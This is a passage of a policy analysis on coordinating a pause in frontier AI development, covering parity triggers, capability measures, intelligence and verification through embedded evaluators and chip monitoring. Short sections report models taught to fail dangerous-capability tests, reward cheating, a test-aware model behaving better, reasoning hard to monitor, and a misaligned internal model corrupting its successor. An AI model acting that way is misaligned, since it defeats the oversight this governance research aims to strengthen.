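Better methods explain part of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, with SpaceXAI's Grok 4. OLMo has nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but it matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks because its developers chose and cleaned their training data carefully. The match covers only those benchmarks, and Grok 4 was no longer at the frontier by 2026. Even so, a developer with 3 percent of the compute could be more dangerous than its share suggests.

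A country can also concentrate its chips in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the amount of compute in a single project matters, not a country's total. At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100 equivalents, more than OpenAI used. If the Chinese government gave two-thirds of them to one developer, that developer would have more than Anthropic did. No Chinese developer had close to that much of its own, so a threshold based on companies' existing shares would leave out the most important project.

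Open-weight developers can have a large influence with few chips of their own because others run their models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. The computing power others use to run a model doesn't count toward its developer's share. Outsiders can also keep improving a downloaded model during a pause.

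Some outsiders, however, may depend on the members' progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The committee was arguing for stricter measures against China, and the word "apparent" leaves it unclear how much Chinese developers could do alone. But if the committee is right, a pause would slow those developers too, because they would have no new American models to copy.

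### Raise the threshold or shorten the pause?

If a capable developer might stay out, the members can refuse to start the pause without it, or start without it and end the pause sooner. Raising the compute threshold is a clumsy way to require its participation. If the developer has 3 percent of the compute, the threshold has to be above 97 percent, which gives each of the eight developers in the example a veto. Naming the developer as a required member is more precise, but lets it delay everyone else's pause.

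How long members can pause while an outsider keeps developing AI depends on their lead, how much of it they want to keep and how fast the outsider advances. Members that are eight months ahead and want to resume while still two months ahead can pause for six months if the outsider keeps its usual speed. They can pause for a year if the outsider relied on copying their models and slows to half its usual speed without new ones to copy.

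A short pause makes sense if six months is enough for the work the members want to do, such as fixing a fault found in testing. If making the next generation of models safe will take two years, or if the outsider could reach a catastrophic level of capability within months, the members need the outsider to join, and a higher threshold is worth the risk of delay.

An agreement among developers could also have two thresholds, one to start a short pause and another to extend it if others joined, as the United States could do with China. For example, a six-month pause might start when the five American developers had signed, and extend to two years if the three Chinese developers joined before it ended. No Chinese developer could then prevent the first six months, and each would know that staying out would gain it at most six months before its rivals resumed training. Anthropic might still refuse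 to pause without a developer in another country.

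## How could "a rival is close" be defined and measured?

If members pause without an outsider joining them, they need to know how far behind the outsider is, and a capability-parity trigger can't work unless somebody measures the gap. The result can depend on the measure used, since two models can be level on one measure and more than a year apart on another.

### Seven yardsticks

| Yardstick | What it measures | Who can observe it | How a developer could game it |
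|---|---|---|---|
| Composite benchmark score | General ability across many tests | Anyone who can use the model | Train on similar questions, or run the model at low effort |
| Months of lag | How long ago the leader had the rival's current ability | Anyone with dated scores for both | Delay or hurry a release |
| Success on dangerous tasks | Whether a model can do a specific kind of harm | Evaluators with access to a version without safeguards | Teach the model to fail or refuse |
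| Length of tasks completed | How long a job, in human working time, the model can finish half the time | Evaluators who have timed people on the same jobs | Train on similar jobs |
| Training compute | Resources that went into a model | The developer, and perhaps its cloud company | Use better algorithms, or split up the training |
| Text prediction | How well a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training | The developer, unless it lets others in | Train the model in a way that worsens its predictions but not its usefulness |
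| Forecast probability | How likely a rival is to reach a goal by some date | Anyone can forecast, but good forecasts need inside information | Choose the forecasters, or define the goal narrowly |

A forecast, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, measures how close a rival is to a goal. Most other measures compare the rival with the leader, and a rival can be a month behind the leader while both are years from the goal. However, a forecast depends on who makes it. Suppose five forecasters put a rival's chance of success at 20, 35, 45, 60 and 80 percent. The median is 45, which falls short of a 50 percent trigger. If someone who says 55 replaced the middle forecaster, the median would rise to 55 and meet the trigger.

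A single benchmark is a poor measure of how close a rival is because the best models soon score near its maximum. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93. Under a trigger based on MMLU, almost every competent rival would now count as close.

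Success on dangerous tasks is the measure most directly related to the reason for pausing, but estimating it precisely takes many attempts. If a model breaks into a test network in five of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 22 to 78 percent. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the plausible range is 41 to 59 percent.

METR measures task length by how long a job takes a person, not how long the model runs. The website Ftrain quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. Converting a gap in task length into a lag in time requires knowing how fast task length doubles. If it doubles every four months, a rival that manages four-hour jobs while the leader manages 16-hour ones is eight months behind. But evaluators need longer and longer jobs to tell the best models apart, and people have to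 do those jobs first. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Training compute has become a worse guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that laws on frontier AI were largely based on the assumption that bigger training runs produced better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Yet Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had generally overestimated how much it used. A rival's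 compute is therefore a better guide to what it could build than to what it has built.

### Three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lag is about 3.5 points.

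Scores for recent leading models typically have a margin of error of two or three points in each direction. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. The gap of 5.2 points equals 4.4 months. Past scores give the same figure, since an American model first passed Kimi K3's level in early March. But Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for the two models overlap slightly. If the errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about one point to nine, or from one month to eight, so nobody could say with confidence whether Moonshot was within three months of the leader.

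Epoch AI also revises its scores as it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points in the September 2026 version and 154.0 in another. That difference equals more than three weeks of progress, though the model didn't change. An agreement would have to specify which version to use.

The conversion from points to months is also uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year, or 4.2 points in three months. Progress was faster in the second half of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 11.5 points more than Fable 5 had in June, which is a pace of about 28 points a year, or seven in three months. The pace also varies by company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observed that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. A developer that wanted its rival to look close could argue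 for the faster trend.

Fable 5.2 scored five points above the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That one release moved the frontier by more than the 3.5-point margin. At a pace of 14 points a year, it took OpenAI from the front to more than four months behind. By 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

### A trigger that switches with each release

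Reversals like this are common. The table applies a 3.5-point trigger to the best released models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Epoch AI's September data, and lists each date the answer changed.

| Date | New model | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | Gap | Close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150.00 | 146.93 | 3.07 | Yes |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 149.97 | 5.10 | No |
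| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 154.98 | 1.24 | Yes |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 154.98 | 3.57 | No |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 158.55 | 155.93 | 2.62 | Yes |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 155.93 | 5.78 | No |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.71 | 162.48 | 0.77 | Yes |

The trigger would have switched seven times in less than nine months. In April it would have been on for a single week, too short a time to wind down a large training run. In March it would have switched off because of 0.07 points, a tiny fraction of the margin of error. (A real pause would have delayed some of these releases, so there would have been fewer switches in practice.)

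A waiting period removes most of the switching. If the answer has to stay the same for 60 days before it takes effect, the trigger turns on once, on 28 November 2025. It is still on when the data end, because no later period with a wide gap lasted 60 days. Averaging works less well here. A trigger based on the average gap over the previous 180 days would have turned on in March 2026, turned off in May and turned on again in July.

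Both methods delay the response. The frontier moves about 2.3 points in 60 days, two-thirds of the margin, and a rival that had drawn level could overtake the leader in that time. Negotiators could compensate by widening the margin to 5.8 points, or five months of frontier progress, but then more rivals would count as close.

Using separate thresholds to switch the trigger on and off avoids the delay. If the trigger came on at 3.5 points and went off only above six, it would have come on in September 2025 and stayed on, since the gap never reached six. But a false alarm would also last longer, because a developer that had stopped over a measurement error could not resume until the gap became much wider.

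### Close in what?

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The calculation used general benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The different dates and methods may explain part of the disparity. If both estimates are accurate, open-weight developers were at the edge of a three-month trigger overall but well outside it for cybersecurity.

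The right domain to measure depends on what the pause is for. If members want to stop before a careless rival can automate AI research, they need to know how good its models are at AI research, and its scores in law or chemistry are mostly irrelevant. A composite score can also hide a dangerous specialty. A rival might be eight months behind overall yet level with the leader in designing viruses.

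An agreement could set a separate trigger for each dangerous domain, but each trigger adds a chance of error. With five independent triggers that each have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41 percent.

### Released or internal models?

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI. According to the profile *Epoch AI*, it relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. On this version, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but an unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3, as 机器之心 reported. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones, which probably favors Claude.

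The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 3.0 points if only released models count, and 9.9 if Anthropic's internal model counts but OpenAI's doesn't. Anthropic's scores rise by 29 points a year on a METR graph, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). At that rate, the first gap is about five weeks and the second about four months, so a three-month trigger would be met only in the first case. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic doesn't know its score.

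Counting only released models is simpler, because anyone can test them. But it would miss much of what matters in a race, since developers use their internal models to build the next ones. While Anthropic's halt on general releases lasts, its score under such a rule would not change, however good its internal models became. Releases also lag behind internal models. By August, Anthropic had an internal model that predicted text almost exactly as well as Fable 5.2, which came out in November. That delay is as long as the margin in a three-month trigger.

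Including internal models in the measurement requires somebody to test them and keep the results confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that this is partly possible. METR saw internal evidence and freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. To trigger a pause, an evaluator with access to both companies could announce only whether the gap was within the margin. This would keep the scores secret but would cover only the models that the companies disclosed to the evaluator.

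The agreement would also have to specify when an internal model starts to count. The end of training is a better starting point than first internal use, because a model in internal use may already be helping to build its successor.

### OpenAI's case for text prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for text prediction as a measure of progress before Altman and Brockman suggested it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that modern AI draws mostly on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of text. This first stage of training is called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks, to improve it at skills such as mathematics and coding.

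Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a 50 percent chance would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91 on OpenAI's test. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761.

Pachocki proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, like those Altman and Brockman later described. Loss is a single number that covers a wide range of abilities, and unlike a score on a benchmark such as MMLU, it doesn't soon reach a ceiling. It can also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares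 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Pachocki's limits are a risk condition, since a developer would stop at them however close its rivals were. Loss is harder to use for deciding whether a rival is close, because developers measure it on different text and divide that text into different pieces. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's test doesn't mean that it predicts text three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable.

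An outside auditor could solve this by testing every model on the same unpublished text. Ivanov did something similar with 19 open-weight models, using text that postdates their training and adjusting for how each model splits it into tokens. The results were similar for code and ordinary web pages. Closed developers would have to give the auditor access to versions of their models from before reinforcement learning, which they don't normally offer.

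Converting a gap in pretraining loss into months is even less stable than converting a gap in ECI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. A three-month lag therefore meant a loss gap of about 0.006 before the change and 0.039 after it. OpenAI's unreleased November model is 0.029 better than GPT-6.2 Astra, a lead of more than a year at the old pace and about two months at the new one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that two years of delayed pretraining research took effect all at once. If so, the faster pace may not last, and a loss margin based on it would soon be too wide.

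### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score about 129 and 147 on Epoch AI's public index, a gap equal to more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but is less capable than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. This objection is hard to answer because it rests on OpenAI's own figures. A parity trigger based on loss could therefore miss a rival that draws level through reinforcement learning.

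Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half as fast as the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, which might satisfy people who want pacing but would not be a pause.

Loss is also easy to game. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that a developer could worsen it by changing how training ends or by giving the model additional goals, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by having a high one. To lower its ECI score, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. An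 auditor could probably detect a trick that crude, but might not recognize that an unusual training schedule was meant to raise the loss.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap would push developers toward smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A small flaw in how a task gives rewards can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledged that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

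Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of the work of building new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

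Using several measures makes the trigger harder to game but requires a rule for when they disagree. Suppose the trigger is a gap of three months or less, and a rival is two months behind on the ECI but seven months behind in cybersecurity. The rival counts as close if one measure within three months is enough, but not if every measure has to be.

Wrongly judging that a rival is close leads to an unnecessary stop under an assist clause and an unnecessary race under a lead clause. Negotiators who want to err toward restraint should therefore let any one measure trigger an assist clause, but require all of them to indicate that a rival is close before a lead clause lapses.

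## How well can anyone know what a rival has built, or whether it has stopped?

Every measure of how close a rival is depends on somebody having access to the rival's models. Before a pause, developers and governments have to estimate what their rivals can do, including with models that no outsider has seen, and a rough estimate may be enough. Once a pause begins, they have to confirm that the rivals have stopped. That requires showing that nobody is training a forbidden model anywhere, at a time when anyone who cheats successfully could take the lead.

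### Testing what rivals release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models as well as American ones. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation.

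A test like this shows the least a rival can do. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing a prompt can significantly change a model's score, so testers who don't know how to get the best out of a model will underrate it. They also can't test models the rival hasn't released. Suppose a rival's newest release is eight months behind the leader's, but the rival holds its models for six months before releasing them and the leader holds its own for one. Their internal models are then only three months apart.

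American officials can examine some unreleased American models, but they must wait for Chinese developers to release theirs. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models and understand their security implications before they reached the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

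### Counting chips and gathering intelligence

Tracking chips and data centers gives only a rough idea of what a rival could have trained, because a dangerous project may not need many chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in nine to ten months. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. The 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary commercial data centers. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by enough to supply 130 such projects.

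A developer needs chips for experiments and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run, and it needs researchers who know how to use them. Counting a developer's chips can therefore rule out some projects.

Intelligence agencies have the best chance of learning about unreleased models, because they can recruit employees, intercept messages and steal documents. They can also notice when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. If a group of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and left their jobs, it might be a similar clue.

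An intelligence agency can seldom publish its evidence without exposing its source. A developer that promised to pause if a Chinese rival drew close would therefore have to take its government's word that this had happened, as would its competitors. The US government has a channel for sharing such assessments. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs its AI task force, which met the leading American developers on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that both sides there repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials could share a one-line assessment of Chinese AI in the same way.

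| Method | What it can reveal about unreleased models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | A minimum level for the developer's current ability | The developer chooses what to release, and when |
| Chip and data-center tracking | What the developer could have trained | Smuggled chips, small sites and better algorithms |
| National intelligence | Possibly test results, plans and dates | Outsiders can't check it, and sources may be wrong or lying |

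### How long could a secret project stay hidden?

Governments have kept large weapons programs secret for years. Syria began building a nuclear reactor around 2001, and Israel bombed it in 2007, a few months after foreign intelligence agencies confirmed what it was. In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union set up a huge biological weapons program under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian organization. Western governments learned its scale only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

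These cases are an imperfect guide because they include only programs that were discovered. An AI project would also be harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. It needs no uranium and produces no germs, but it needs a steady supply of advanced chips, which come from very few factories.

Suppose other countries' agencies have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project. A project that needs ten months has about a 75 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 34 percent for one that needs three years and 17 percent for one that needs five. The 30 percent figure is invented, and there is no data from AI projects to replace it. But the calculation shows why a detection system that would be excellent against a slow weapons program could be too slow to catch a faster AI project.

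A cheater can finish sooner by using more chips, but this makes the project easier to detect. With 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000, the same training run would take a month, but it would need about 140 megawatts and a much larger building. A long pause gives agencies more years to find a project, and also gives the project more years to succeed with few chips.

### What a report of "close" is worth

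Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is close, and analysts report "close" 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. In 100 such cases, the analysts correctly report "close" in 16 of the 20 where the rival is close, and raise false alarms in 16 of the other 80. A report of "close" is therefore right only half the time.

A report of "close" from a second team of analysts would raise the chance to 80 percent if they used separate evidence, but would add little if they relied on the same informant as the first team. A single report of "not close" would lower the chance from the original 20 percent to about 6 percent.

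Whether 50 percent is enough to justify a pause depends on how bad each mistake would be. A developer that pauses too early loses revenue and part of its lead, but one that pauses too late may already have helped to cause a catastrophe, or may find that neither side can slow down safely anymore. Suppose that pausing when the rival isn't close does 3 units of harm, continuing when it is close does 10, and the right choice does none.

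| Evidence | Chance that the rival is close | Expected cost of pausing | Expected cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Analysts report "close" | 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysts report "not close" | 6% | 2.8 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, the developer should continue until analysts report "close" and then pause. But if the harm from pausing too late is 100 instead of 10, it should pause whatever the analysts report, because even a 6 percent chance of that mistake is too great a risk. If the harm from pausing too early is 12 and the harm from pausing too late is still 10, it should continue whatever they report. Better intelligence can therefore settle the question only for people who think the two mistakes are about equally bad. It won't resolve a disagreement between someone who expects extinction and someone who mainly fears losing the race.

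### The missile gap

American intelligence raised a false alarm of this kind between 1957 and 1961. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

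| Date of the US estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

The Soviet Union probably had about four ICBMs in 1961, while the United States had several dozen. American analysts had overestimated the Soviet number because they started from what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that the Soviet government wanted to produce that many. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American agencies also had their own interests. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs and wanted more, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

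Spy satellites did the most to correct the error. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. But by the time of the September 1961 estimate, Kennedy had already asked Congress to pay for more missiles.

Anyone who estimates Chinese AI from the number of chips could repeat the analysts' mistake of treating what a rival could build as what it has built. The mistake would be harder to correct this time. Early Soviet ICBMs needed enormous launch sites with their own railway lines, which photographs could show, but no photograph of a data center shows how capable the models inside it are. A Chinese developer that wanted investors might also exaggerate, as Khrushchev did, and an American developer that wanted fewer rules might be glad to believe the exaggeration.

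Analysts can also underestimate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### Why a stop is hard to confirm

Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A silo has one purpose and stays in place for decades, while a training run may last only weeks, in a building that looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The finished model is a set of files that fits on a few disk drives. Anthropic added that a member of a pause agreement that secretly cheated could take the lead.

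Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from the higher standard of verifying compliance. An intelligence agency might detect a secret training run by luck, through one unhappy employee. To verify a pause, members need a method that would probably have caught a violation if there had been one. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related dispute about safety, in which some researchers want developers to prove that their models are safe, instead of governments having to prove that the models are dangerous. A pause could likewise require each member to prove that it has stopped.

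The Council on Foreign Relations concluded from Anthropic's warning that the history of arms control is an inadequate model for AI. Anthropic was more hopeful and pointed to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, though it warned that such verification systems took decades to build. Under that treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the inspectors measured and X-rayed what left the factory. Inspectors of an AI pause would also have to tell permitted products from banned ones, but a developer can send a model out of a data center over a cable, which leaves no physical object to inspect.

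### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider can learn most about a developer by working inside it. Amodei called embedding evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Testing finished models isn't a substitute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model still used only by the company's own staff could try to corrupt its successor. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is even stronger for a pause, because a developer that breaks one has no need to release the model, and outsiders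 would then have nothing to test.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators. A team from METR began work at Anthropic in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI announced its pilot program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

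| Company and evaluator | Terms | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with employee-like access | Assess risks and publish the results |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with limited access | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| OpenAI: METR | Access to records and versions of a model from one very large training run | Look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's own tests missed |
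| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks on site | Review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Researchers who study models' inner workings | Help to monitor and debug training |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

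Verifying a pause depends heavily on whether evaluators can speak privately with employees. A company could leave a forbidden project out of the records it gives evaluators, but it would find it harder to keep every engineer quiet. Employees would be much less likely to report the project if the company knew they were talking to evaluators.

The evaluators also can't publish everything they find. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz praised the evaluators chosen and their planned work, but judged that the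 program doesn't meet Altman's original promise. Anthropic can also require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

Redaction is less of a problem for checking a pause than for explaining a risk, because an evaluator could report that a company had trained nothing above the limit without revealing how it trains its models. Anthropic says compute and training details can be too commercially sensitive to publish, but evaluators can examine them in private. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company that the other had stopped.

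METR couldn't verify a pause under its present terms with OpenAI. Studying one training run in depth helps find misbehavior, but it doesn't show whether the company is running another elsewhere. For that, METR would need a list of all the chips OpenAI owns or rents, records of what each group of chips has been used for, and permission to make unannounced checks. It would also need permission to tell OpenAI's competitors the result. Six people could not examine that much activity by hand, so they would depend on automated records that the company itself keeps.

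Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programs may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. At Anthropic, METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which at least led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Embedded evaluators can therefore help estimate what a developer has built, even when nobody has agreed to stop.

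### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could bring outside auditors to more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

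The original text had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

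The auditors have no deadlines, and the commitments are voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. An auditor could satisfy it by visiting occasionally, without the employee-like access Amodei wanted.

The auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, for example in preventing its models from breaking into other computer systems. The Accord doesn't limit training, so they have no reason to check whether a company has stopped. It could still make a later pause easier to verify, because a company can expand an existing auditor's duties faster than it can hire a new auditor and agree on terms. No Chinese developer signed, so the Accord doesn't help with the hardest part of the problem, which is verifying what Chinese developers are doing.

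### Watching the chips

Evaluators need a way to check the records a company gives them. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to account for each snapshot by showing the training run it came from. The developer could not easily fake a snapshot's history, because inspectors could repeat small parts of the training and compare the results.

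Random checks don't have to cover many chips. Suppose a developer has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000, or 1 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the developer uses only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26 percent, but the run takes ten times as long, which gives inspectors more time to check again.

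The method has two large gaps. First, it needs chips that can record snapshots their owner can't alter, and the chips already in data centers weren't built for that. Second, inspectors can sample only the chips on the developer's list. If 10,000 smuggled chips are in an undeclared warehouse, examining every chip in the official data centers won't find them.

Most versions of a pause would let companies keep serving customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish running models from training them. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp, describes a possible approach in which chips would exchange data at high speed only within a small, fixed group. Such a group could run a finished model, but training a large one across many groups would be very slow.

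Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction. Much of the work is having a model attempt tasks repeatedly, which looks much like answering customers, and chips in different places can do it with little communication between them. As companies rely more on reinforcement learning, a limit designed to stop pretraining will prevent less of the improvement in models.

### Inspecting data centers

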